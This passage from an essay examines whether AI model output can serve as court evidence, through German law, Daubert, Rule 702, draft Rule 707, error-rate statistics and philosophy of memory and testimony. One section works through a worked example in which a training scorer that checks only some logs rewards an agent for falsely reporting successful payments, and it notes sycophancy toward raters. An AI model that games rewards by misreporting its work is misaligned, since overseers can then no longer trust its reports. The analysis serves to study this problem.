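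Germany has no general rule against hearsay. Under section 261 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, the court decides according to its free conviction, formed from the whole of the trial. But under section 250, if proof of a fact depends on a person's perception, the court must examine that person and may not read out a written statement instead. Like the American rule, section 250 refers to a person, so it doesn't cover a model's output. Roth reports that Germany also has no express law on satellite evidence, though its courts may require an expert.

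A German court could therefore hear the detective's testimony, but it would have to explain in a written judgment why it believed the accusation, and a higher court could overturn the verdict if the explanation had gaps. German law already has a rule for a comparable source, an informant whose name the authorities keep secret and whose words a police officer relays in court. The court may convict only if other important evidence supports what the informant said. If the same rule applied to the chatbot, the accusation would be admissible but would have almost no effect until the prosecution found other evidence against the night manager.

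## Legal argument: testing a model's output as expert evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks a model's output is more like an expert's opinion than an absent witness's account. If so, a court can do without an oath, because courts judge expert opinion by the method behind it, and lawyers can examine a method whether or not a person used it.

A medical case suits this test better than the burglary, because courts don't let human experts tell a jury who committed a crime either. Suppose a woman has a chest scan in 2024 and the radiologist reports it as clear. Two years later her doctors find lung cancer. She sues the radiologist in federal court, since they live in different states. Her lawyer uploads the old scan to a general-purpose model and asks what the radiologist missed. The model's answer is that the scan shows a nine-millimetre nodule (a small lump) in the upper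 right lung, and that the radiologist should have reported it.

### What *Daubert* and Rule 702 require

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The parents of two children with malformed limbs blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of patients had found no link, so the parents' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded these opinions because scientists did not generally accept the methods, which had been the usual test since a 1923 case about an early lie detector. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules had replaced that test. Judges now have to look into the reasoning themselves, and the Court suggested five things to consider:

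- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- how often it goes wrong
- whether other specialists have reviewed it, usually through publication
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

A method need not satisfy all five factors. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the test to experts who rely on experience. The expert in that case had examined a burst tyre and blamed a defect. The Court asked whether looking at the tyre and feeling it could support his conclusion about that tyre, even if this is a sensible way to inspect tyres in general.

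Rule 702 turns the test into four requirements, and the patient's lawyer would have to satisfy each of them. The opinion must:

- *Help the jury* understand the evidence or decide a fact. The scan passes easily, because jurors can't read one.
- *Rest on sufficient facts or data.* A chest scan consists of hundreds of images. If the lawyer uploaded four screenshots, they may leave out the neighbouring images that would show the "nodule" to be a blood vessel seen end-on.
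- *Come from reliable principles and methods.* Most of the dispute would be here.
- *Reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.* A well-tested way of finding nodules does not support the further claim that the radiologist should have reported this one. That depends on what competent radiologists do. A fair way to find out would be to mix the scan in with others and show them to several radiologists who know nothing about the lawsuit.

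An amendment in December 2023 tightened the rule. The party offering an opinion must now persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets all four requirements. The Advisory Committee explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury as matters of weight. The amendment also reworded the last requirement to apply to the opinion itself, which makes it easier to stop an expert from claiming more than the method supports. The patient's lawyer therefore can't answer a doubt about the model by saying that the jury will take it into account. But the judge only has to find that the method of looking for the nodule is probably reliable, not that the nodule is probably there.

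### What counts as the method

It is fairly clear what to test in a program built only to find lung nodules, because it takes one kind of scan and returns one kind of answer. A general-purpose model does many unrelated tasks, so "asking a chatbot" is too broad to count as a method, just as "asking a doctor" would be.

*Kumho Tire* points to a narrow definition of the method: everything that could have changed the model's answer about this scan. That includes the model version, the developer's instructions, the lawyer's question, the form in which the model received the images, the sampling settings, any tools the model used, and the number of times the lawyer asked. If any of these was different during testing, the tests examined a different method, though perhaps a similar one. The training procedure would be too broad a definition, since it is the same for every question. A judge who learned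 that the developer trained the model to predict text and then rewarded good answers would know almost nothing about how it reads scans.

The first problem is that a provider can change the model behind an unchanged product name. The lawyer may have queried the model in March, the expert may test it in September, and the trial may take place the following year. If the provider has withdrawn the March version by then, nobody can test it, and tests of its successor are only indirect evidence about it. A lawyer who expects a challenge could avoid this problem by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy.

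A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the test scans. Hospitals and universities have put large collections of scans online, often with the radiologists' reports attached. A model trained on such a scan may reproduce the report even if it can't read a new scan. The expert should therefore test the model on unpublished scans or scans made after its training ended. The context supplied with the patient's own scan can also give away the answer. If the lawyer's file was called "missed cancer", or contained a letter from the patient's new doctors, the model could have reported a nodule without reading the image.

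Even a clean test has to use data that resemble the case. Suppose the test scans came from heavy smokers and were made on a new scanner, but the patient is a forty-year-old who never smoked and was scanned on an old one. Some of the test results may still apply to the patient, but someone with medical knowledge has to explain why.

### What three hundred correct answers prove

Suppose the patient's expert fixes the version, the settings and the question, runs the model on 300 relevant scans whose true state doctors have since confirmed, and finds no errors. This result would not establish that the model's error rate is zero, although it would be natural to tell the jury so.

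A model that does make errors could still have passed by luck. If its true error rate is *p*, and the scans are independent of one another, the chance that it gets all 300 right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 0.5%, that chance is 22%, so a perfect score would be no great surprise. For an error rate of 1%, it is 4.9%. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

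At 95% confidence, 300 tests without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%. When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives this upper limit approximately. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without an error. A single error in the 300 tests would raise it to about 1.6%.

Forensic scientists have had to accept the same reasoning. In 2016 a panel of scientists advising President Obama reviewed an FBI study in which fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 600 comparisons of prints from different people. The panel thought jurors should hear that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306.

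An overall error rate also combines false alarms and missed nodules, which matter differently in court. If 270 of the 300 scans were clear and 30 had nodules, the limit on the false alarm rate is about 1.1%, but the limit on the miss rate is about 10%, because only 30 scans could reveal a miss. The patient says a nodule was there, so her case depends on the false alarm rate. If the radiologist's lawyer ran the same model and it called the scan clear, the 10% limit would apply to his evidence.

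The false-alarm limit also gives a more cautious likelihood ratio. If a model finds every nodule and has a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, the ratio is about 90. If it never raised a false alarm, the ratio would be infinite, and a single report of a nodule would be conclusive. A ratio of 90 is still strong evidence, far stronger than the chatbot's accusation in the burglary could plausibly be.

All of this holds for further scans of the same kind, put to the same model in the same way. It is little evidence of how the model would answer a differently worded question. Suppose that the expert asked the model to "list any abnormalities", while the lawyer had asked what the radiologist missed, which implies that there was something to miss. If the lawyer's wording led the model to report a nodule in one out of five clear scans, the expert's 300 results would be the same, because none of those tests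 used that wording. Running more tests with the neutral wording wouldn't help, because they would only measure more precisely how the model answers a question that nobody asked in the case.

The remedy is to run the same scans again with the lawyer's own words. A model is easier to test in this way than a radiologist, who would remember the scans and guess the experiment's purpose. Experiments with leading questions show that wording can change the answer, so a judge has good reason to insist on this second run.

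Testing a single wording is not enough if the lawyer tried several and kept the best answer. If each wording has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten wordings makes the model report a nodule in a clear scan is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The errors probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but the expert should still test the lawyer's whole method of asking ten questions and picking one answer.

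The remaining *Daubert* factors add less. Peer review takes months, so a published study may describe a version that is no longer in use. General acceptance depends on which experts are asked, and radiologists' acceptance of a specialised nodule detector would not be evidence about a chatbot. Standards for controlling how the model is used are more promising, because the parties can create them. Before opening the patient's file, an expert could write down the version, the question, the number of runs and the rule for combining the answers. The expert could then run the patient's scan along with a hundred others.

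### Letting the other side try to break it

The radiologist's lawyer has no reason to trust tests that the patient's expert designed, so he will want *adversarial testing*, in which someone looks for the conditions under which a system fails.

Defendants have mostly fought for access to source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to let the defence examine the code of TrueAllele, the DNA program from the Potsdam case, on condition that the defence kept it secret. Code matters for a program like that because programmers wrote its rules for weighing DNA. For a language model, the code mainly specifies the arithmetic, and whatever the model has learned about lungs is in its billions of numbers, which nobody can simply read through. The lawyer would gain far more from being able to run the exact version of the model many times, with the complete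 record of what the patient's side typed and received.

He could repeat the original request a hundred times and count how often the model reports the nodule. He could ask the model the same question about a hundred scans of healthy lungs. He could flip the patient's images from left to right. If the model still reports a nodule in the upper right lung, it probably didn't get the location from the images.

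Anyone with a subscription to a popular chatbot can do most of this if the version still exists. Access is harder when a company sells a system only to police forces or hospitals. Under the draft note to Rule 707, the judge should consider whether opponents and independent evaluators have access, such as through "meaningfully available research licenses", which would let outside scientists run the software. It is useful to ask about access before a case arises, because a defendant who gets it three weeks before trial may not have the time or money to assemble a hundred scans.

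### Draft Rule 707

If a radiologist relies on the model and testifies for the patient, Rule 702 clearly applies. But suppose the patient's lawyer calls only the paralegal who uploaded the scan, and she reads the model's answer aloud. She is not an expert and gives no opinion of her own. The Advisory Committee thinks Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a witness like her, and gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. In practice, the patient would usually need a medical expert anyway, to say what a competent radiologist would have done. The gap matters more in criminal cases, where the person who ran the system may be a police officer.

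After its May 2, 2025 meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules asked permission to publish a new rule for comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). The published draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same output would have to satisfy Rule 702 when it came from a witness. The committee rewrote the draft a year later, after the comments.

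| | Published August 2025 | Revised May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence", in the words of a 2020 federal statute |
| Reliability | Refers to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert | Does not demand one | Ordinarily demands one to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; the court may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances" |
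| Notice | None | Reasonable notice, so that the other side can respond |
| Exempt | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so certain that a judge may accept them without proof |

Although the rule covers evidence offered without an expert, the party offering it usually needs one to satisfy the judge, normally before the trial. Once the judge admits the output, the party could present it to the jury without her. The committee accepts in its note that this leaves nobody to cross-examine. The other side could still attack the output with its own expert, with studies, or with earlier answers that contradict it. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of large law firms and corporations, asks whether this is enough to test the evidence meaningfully at trial. For the scan, it probably isn't. If an expert can explain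 the model to the judge before the trial, it is hard to see why she should not also explain it to the jury.

Instead, the note suggests that the judge consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The warning is true, but it applies equally to a nodule detector with a 1% error rate and to a chatbot that agrees with whatever the lawyer suggests. Depending on how seriously they take it, jurors may end up trusting both or distrusting both. They would learn more from the false-alarm rate and a plain statement of which question the testers asked.

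The note also lists what judges should consider apart from access: whether the training data represented people like those in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether its output is reproducible, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose. The patient's lawyer could meet most of these demands with careful work. The exception is training data, because developers of general-purpose models rarely disclose it in enough detail to show how many scans of which patients it contained. Good testing on similar patients can make up for that. The note also warns against "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend. This warning is easy to apply to a parking camera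 used to identify burglars, but much harder to apply to a product that its makers intend for almost any use.

Its treatment of systems that nobody can explain matters most for language models. If no one can say how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party offering it has not proved the method reliable. That party may overcome the problem by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Nobody can yet fully trace how a large model arrives at a particular reading of a scan, so the general presumption would exclude the reading unless validation showed that the model's error rate was low.

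That order seems right. The note compares such systems to experts who rely on experience and must explain how it leads to their conclusion. A judge could easily make the mistake of accepting a model's explanation in place of the tests, because a model will produce a fluent one on request, citing the nodule's edges and density. That explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation from a radiologist who looked at the images herself would be different, but then the jury might as well hear her opinion instead of the model's.

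The rule also has a gap, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The detective's opinion that the night manager did it probably would not count. A judge could exclude that opinion on other grounds, but Bellin's hearsay proposal would cover it more directly.

### Whether courts need the rule

Public commenters disagreed mainly about whether there is a problem to solve. According to the Advisory Committee, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association said that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The US Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, disagreed. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026) reports that the department's letter predicted problems "where few problems currently exist"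 and argued that the existing rules already cover AI evidence.

Neither side had a good count of how often the problem occurs. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a challenge to an alleged deepfake, but that figure covers forgeries, not AI output offered in good faith that happens to be wrong. A count based on rulings would also be too low wherever the police did not disclose that they had used AI. The Justice Department's position deserves somewhat less weight too, since its own prosecutors would have to do the extra work.

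Its argument about existing rules is stronger. Rule 701 already stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, and any judge may exclude evidence that is likely to mislead the jury, so a firm judge could exclude the paralegal's printout today. The American Bar Association similarly called Rule 707 redundant, according to *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), from the expert-witness directory LexVisio. The committee answers that Rule 702 is "not obviously applicable" when no expert testifies, and that a party should not escape the reliability test by choosing not to call an expert. Rule 701 doesn't fully solve this problem, because the paralegal can say that the opinion isn't hers. The balance favours adopting Rule 707, because a redundant rule would do little harm, while the lack of a necessary one could lead to a defendant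 losing his liberty.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. The foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise and limited government, supported the rule's goals but thought its text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A lawyer who had always assumed she needed an expert might read the rule as instructions for doing without one. Roth, who testified at a hearing on January 29, 2026, replied in a letter that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the law, but a new rule can draw attention to a practice that has been lawful for years. The May revision largely meets the objection by normally requiring an expert. This disadvantages defendants who can't afford one, since the note does not list poverty among the exceptional circumstances.

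The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. Others accepted the aim but objected to borrowing Rule 702's wording. A submission in the packet that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearings asked for standards written specifically for machines, so that judges would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The committee's concern was that the same output would then face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it. The revised draft keeps Rule 702's requirements and puts the advice about machines in the note, which is a reasonable compromise, although the note is not binding.

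Most commentators agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad. Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude messages a machine only transmits and would apply whether or not anyone calls the program AI. The committee instead chose "artificial intelligence", which it defined as a machine-based system that, for human-defined objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A satnav's estimated time of arrival arguably fits that definition. Roth's phrase seems better because it describes what makes the evidence risky and will not become outdated as the technology changes.

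### Where the rule stands

The committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to move the rule forward. It kept the revised draft, agreed that the changes were large enough to need a new round of public comment, and declined to start that round until technology experts had examined the text in the autumn. Bellin writes in the abstract, which Solum reproduces, that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the August 2025 wording, but the committee kept the proposal under consideration in May.

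The autumn meeting was held in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that it opened with a panel on deepfakes, where an OpenAI lawyer doubted that science would ever provide a way to detect AI images. That discussion concerns a separate draft on forged evidence, Rule 901(c). Published accounts do not make clear whether the committee voted on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI.

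As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is a draft with no legal force, and the last clear decision on it, in May, was to hold it for further study. If the committee revives it, the rule would still have to go through the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Ontario may adopt its own rules on AI-generated evidence sooner. Its civil rules committee expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026). In the meantime, a federal judge faced with the paralegal's printout can apply Rule 702 by analogy, exclude the model's answer as misleading, or let the jury hear it.

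## Philosophical argument: what a model has in place of memory and motive

If the judge lets the jury hear the detective, the prosecutor will probably point out that the chatbot, unlike the neighbour, has no grudge against the night manager. The defence lawyer will answer that the chatbot didn't see anything. Both claims are about what lies behind an assertion, and philosophers were debating memory and motive long before chatbots existed.

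### What remembering requires

The standard account of memory comes from "Remembering", a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Sutton and Windhorst (2009) quote its three conditions in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. To remember an event, a person must represent it now with reasonable accuracy, and must have observed it at the time. The observation must also have left a memory trace in her, a lasting state that now helps to produce the representation.

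Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, use an example to show why the trace matters. A man called Roger goes to a magic show and later loses his memory in an accident. If he makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail, he is only imagining it. If his friend Lane, who heard about the show from Roger before the accident, tells him the story, Roger has relearned it. His experience of the show is then one cause of what he says, but only through Lane, and none of it survives in Roger.

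Cross-examination is one reason for a court to care whether Roger remembers, even if he is right. Someone who remembers an event can usually say more about it than she has so far. If a lawyer asks the neighbour about the street lamp, she can search her memory, and her answer may come from the same night as the rest of her story. Roger has only what Lane gave him, so if a lawyer presses him for more, he will either say nothing or make something up.

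The other reason is independence. In the earlier example, a source with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised the probability of the manager's guilt from 20% to 69%. A second, equally good witness who saw him separately would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the probability to about 95%. A second witness who only repeated what the first one told her would leave the probability at 69%, however sincere she was.

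Sutton and Windhorst think the causal account is too strict. Suppose a man sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone he trusts then tells him it was green, and he comes to remember it that way. His account is now more accurate, but by Martin and Deutscher's conditions it is less of a memory. People regularly absorb what others tell them into their memories, as experiments on eyewitnesses confirm. But the strict account gives the right answer for a court, because the man's testimony that the car was green adds no evidence to the word of the person who told him.

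### What models have instead of a trace

A model that answers from training, as with the sentence about locks, fails the second condition because it observed nothing. Training does change the model lastingly, but mostly through other people's reports. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that such a model can also inherit the effects of the writers' own corrections. Where the writers checked their claims against the world, as locksmiths have to, what the model inherits is a decent guide. But Reynolds points out that propaganda can leave patterns in text as persistent as those left by careful measurement.

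Models retain general patterns from their training better than specific details. A model can therefore describe a subject well and still invent the quotations, reference numbers and author lists that a reader would use to check the description. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter. When they asked for a citation, it supplied a summary of a paper that does not exist. They compare this error to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from.

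Losing the source weakens a claim as evidence, because an overseer can't tell whether the claim goes back to ten observers or to one observer whom nine writers copied. A web search can fix much of this problem by putting an actual record in the model's context.

Training can leave a model with more than phrases. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its output changed when the researchers altered that representation. But the moves in an Othello game completely determine the position, whereas no text in any chatbot's training data determined who was at the shop's back door.

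The sentence about the rota is most like the answers of a student in Martin and Deutscher's paper. He can't remember the formulae in a chemistry book, so he burns them into his palm with a hot needle, and in the examination he feels the marks and writes the formulae down correctly. He doesn't remember the book, only what he wrote on his hand. A model that summarises a file is in much the same position, and an overseer can check the file. But if the manager left early and nobody wrote it down, asking the model more questions won't reveal it, though a colleague on the same shift might remember.

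An agent's report of its own work comes closest to memory, because the software typically keeps a running record of the agent's steps in the context. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it, and accepted that these creatures remember as humans do. A trace can be stored anywhere, provided that the past event produced it and it helps produce the present account. By that standard, an agent with its record in the context arguably remembers what it did. An agent that has to look the record up in an archive is more like someone who learns from an old diary what she once did, which the philosopher Christoph Hoerl distinguishes from remembering.

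An overseer can leave that question open because she can read the agent's log. A court has to infer the quality of the neighbour's trace from her answers, since nobody can inspect it. But a log showing that the agent opened each statement doesn't show that it compared each one with the alarm record. On long tasks, some systems also replace the early part of the task record with the model's own summary. The agent then knows about its early work only in the way Roger knows about the magic show after talking to Lane.

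That leaves the model's remark that it ruled out the cleaner because her account was consistent. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating such a remark as evidence of what it describes. The remark must be about the system that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. The second condition is close to Martin and Deutscher's requirement of a trace, applied over a very short interval.

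Šekrst studied statements about consciousness in small models whose developers had published their training data, including a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. After the first stage of training, the probability that this model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" was 0.1%, and it rose to 25% after training on example dialogues, in which such denials were common. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers halved how often the model produced a claim to be conscious when asked directly. Yet when Šekrst told the finished model to set its guidelines aside, it produced that claim 76% of the time.

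People who rate answers compare texts and can't see any inner state, so this procedure wouldn't correct the denials if they were false. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence about consciousness. This leaves open whether a much larger model correctly describes its reasoning about the cleaner. To find out, a researcher would have to identify the relevant internal state by some means other than the report, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the report changes.

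*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people accept a model's word about facts but dismiss its word about its inner states. Some of that difference is justified, because an overseer can check a model's answers about locks against real locks. But the ability to check factual answers doesn't justify dismissing a model's claims to be conscious while quoting its denials as evidence.

### Confabulation or hallucination

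People usually call a model's invented facts "hallucinations". Berberette and colleagues object that a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas a language model doesn't perceive anything. They prefer "confabulation", the psychological term for producing false memories without meaning to deceive.

Michaelian and Robins's example of Roger suggests an even better reason to prefer the word "confabulation". Roger's made-up story of the magic show is a confabulation even though every detail is true, so the word can describe how an account came about rather than whether it is wrong, which is a distinction overseers need. If a model makes up a plausible case reference that turns out to exist, the overseer has been lucky and shouldn't trust the next one any more than before.

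"Confabulation" fits other errors less well. The Utah report about the officer who became a frog started from words that were on the recording, so "misreading" describes it better. In patients, confabulation is a failure of a memory that once worked, while a model produces its inventions by the same process as its correct answers from training. Using the word also means taking a position on motive, because its definition includes "without meaning to deceive."

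A third candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that is indifferent to the truth. Hicks and colleagues applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. Reynolds thinks the relevant facts have no route into the answer, so the remedy is to supply one rather than to improve the model's attitude. His diagnosis is more useful to an overseer because it identifies what to add. Reynolds predicts that access to records will help with missing citations but not much with missing measurements, and that a measuring instrument will do the reverse. He proposes experiments to test this.

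### Why courts ask about interest

In *United States v. Abel* (1984), John Abel was tried for bank robbery, and an accomplice, Kurt Ehle, testified against him. A defence witness, Robert Mills, said Ehle had told him in prison of a plan to accuse Abel falsely. The prosecution then had Ehle testify that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members swore to lie for one another. The Supreme Court held that the jury could hear this, although the Federal Rules of Evidence contain no provision on impeachment for bias. The Court described bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", and listed liking, dislike, fear and self-interest as possible causes.

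Jurors couldn't see into Mills's mind, but they could learn whom he had reason to protect and weigh his testimony accordingly. The phrase "unconsciously or otherwise" matters for models because it means a witness can be biased without intending to deceive.

The rewards of post-training can produce a slant in the same way. Take the agent that pays a company's suppliers, and suppose that some payments fail during its training. The scorer gives one point for a report of success and half a point for an honest report of failure. It checks the log in one case out of ten, and if a report of success was false, it deducts a point instead of giving one. A false report then earns on average

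0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 for honesty, so if the agent produces both kinds of report during training, the training will favour the false ones. To reverse this, the scorer would have to deduct more than four points for each false report it catches, or check more than a quarter of the logs. Someone considering perjury might do a similar sum. The model doesn't need to do it, because the training procedure strengthens whichever kind of report has scored better.

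Reynolds makes the same point about approval. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their ratings may learn accurately what raters like, while its users take its answers as statements about the world. Some researchers have measured this tendency to agree, and others have tried to counter it and similar problems by rewarding models for confessing.

There are good objections to calling any of this an interest. The model has no stake in whether the manager goes to prison. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current models can be sanctioned for what they say. Their example, quoted by Williams and Bayne (2024) in *Chatting with Bots*, is a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record of errors, but a bad record does not harm it.

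A human interest also has a direction. Once jurors know that the manager sacked the neighbour's brother, they know which way to discount the neighbour's story. A reward for approval has no fixed direction, so the same model may lean towards guilt when the detective asks and towards innocence when the defence lawyer does. Some training even rewards the truth, as when a program scores the model by checking a proof or running its code. The fact that a developer trained a model with rewards is therefore no more damaging in itself than the fact that a technician draws a salary.

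These objections show that a reward isn't a motive in the sense that matters for blame, but they don't rule out treating it as a source of bias when assessing evidence. Mills's membership of the gang mattered to the jury only as a sign that his testimony might be slanted, and an overseer can test a model for slant directly. The defence lawyer should therefore ask what the scorers could see and which answer the detective's question suggested.

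### The oath and perjury

US federal rules require a witness to give an oath or affirmation in a form meant to impress the duty to tell the truth on her conscience. The federal perjury statute punishes a witness who wilfully states something important that she does not believe. Both assume that she has beliefs her words can contradict, can choose whether to lie, and would be worse off if punished.

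Whether models have anything like beliefs is an open question. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along that direction, the model treated false statements as true and true statements as false. A state like that could make sense of the idea that a model can assert what it "disbelieves", but it would not give the model anything to lose by doing so.

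An oath in a prompt might improve a model's answers, but it would do so by changing the context, as any other instruction does. Its value would be whatever improvement someone could measure in the likelihood ratio. A developer can also retrain a model after it makes a false statement. Retraining may correct the next version, but it is a poor substitute for the threat of a perjury charge, which can restrain a witness who has never been punished and doesn't know which of her statements anyone will check.

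### No motive, therefore no lies, therefore reliable

With the remark about grudges, the prosecutor invites the jury to make two mistaken inferences: that a source without a motive won't lie, and that a source that won't lie is reliable.

A machine with no motive of its own can still serve someone else's, as in what Roth calls falsehood by design, and the officer in *Gibson* put his own aim into the prompt. Training can also slant an answer even if nobody wants a false one. If "lie" means only a deliberate falsehood by the model itself, the first step may hold, but it rules out very little of what should worry the jury.

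The second step confuses sincerity with accuracy. A stopped clock is usually wrong even though it can't lie. The reasoning sounds convincing because it works quite well for people. Courts value a passer-by with no connection to either side, but they do so because she was there and could see what happened. Having no motive to lie makes her a better witness to what she observed, but it can't make a witness out of a source that observed nothing.

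The argument also covers only motives for lying. People have reasons to be accurate too, such as keeping a job, avoiding embarrassment or staying out of prison. A jury that gives the chatbot credit for having no grudge should also consider that it has no reputation to protect.

### Whether a model can testify

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone's word a reason to believe it. On the *assurance view*, the speaker vouches for the claim. If a friend says that the library doesn't have a certain book, she takes responsibility for being right, which gives her listener a reason to believe her beyond the evidence of her past accuracy. Elizabeth Fricker takes face-to-face telling as the central case of testimony, and in her talk *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) she called the output of ChatGPT and Siri fake testimony. Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that asserting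 is an action for which the speaker must be able to answer. A machine therefore can't be held to account for what it says if it can't be held responsible for its actions.

People can be right to believe a model, just as they are right to believe a thermometer, which doesn't vouch for anything. On the assurance view, an overseer can't take the chatbot's word that the night manager is guilty, but can treat its answer as an instrument reading. The overseer then needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong.

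*Reliability views* start from that question. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws on this tradition in saying that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intention, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. Philosophers also disagree about whether a listener needs evidence of reliability before believing anyone. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say yes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the fear of gullibility as one of their main reasons. Their opponents think people may trust one another by default. Even if that is right, the default is hard to extend to an AI model, because it is so unlike a person.

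Billy Wheeler's "Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots", summarized in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), applies reliabilism to machines. Wheeler holds that testifiers, unlike instruments, can deceive, and that some robots can testify because people can design robots to deceive. This is a problem for the prosecutor, because on Wheeler's view a chatbot that couldn't deceive would be an instrument, and the jury would have no reason to treat it as a witness.

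Ofer Freiman and Boaz Miller propose a category of *quasi-testimony*. In the definition Williams and Bayne quote, it covers output that designers have made to resemble testimony closely enough and that conforms to a standard similar to the one for human testimony. Date stamps on digital photographs and recorded announcements both qualify. An overseer can use the category as a reminder to check which standard the output meets, but it is too broad to distinguish a chatbot from a date stamp.

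Butlin and Viebahn consider assertion in its ordinary sense and set a higher bar for it. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model with only the first stage of training fails the first requirement, because its function is to continue text. Training for correctness may give it a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement because losing credibility isn't bad for it, even though people can keep track of its credibility and training may make it sensitive to their judgments.

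Williams and Bayne accept much of this but argue that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something close to asserting, although she may only partly understand the word and doesn't guard her reputation. They call this *proto-assertion* and put chatbots in the same category, with different strengths and weaknesses. The self-calibrating thermometer falls well short because it can't explain or defend a reading. Williams and Bayne's position seems the most accurate description of current models, but it doesn't help a jury decide how much weight to give an output. A chatbot's ability to defend its answers brings it closer to asserting, but it may also make a jury more likely to believe a wrong answer.

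### Who answers for an error

None of these accounts gives an overseer an error rate. In practice, they disagree about responsibility. One group of philosophers treats a machine's output as *proxy assertion*, in which someone else speaks through the machine. Williams and Bayne describe Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. They also discuss a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and endorses whatever it produces.

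This works well for the shop's returns chatbot and the company's payment agent, where an organisation set up the system to act for it. It works badly for the burglary, because the chatbot's developer knew nothing about the night manager and the detective asked a question rather than making a claim. Williams and Bayne object more generally that a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious person behind the words.

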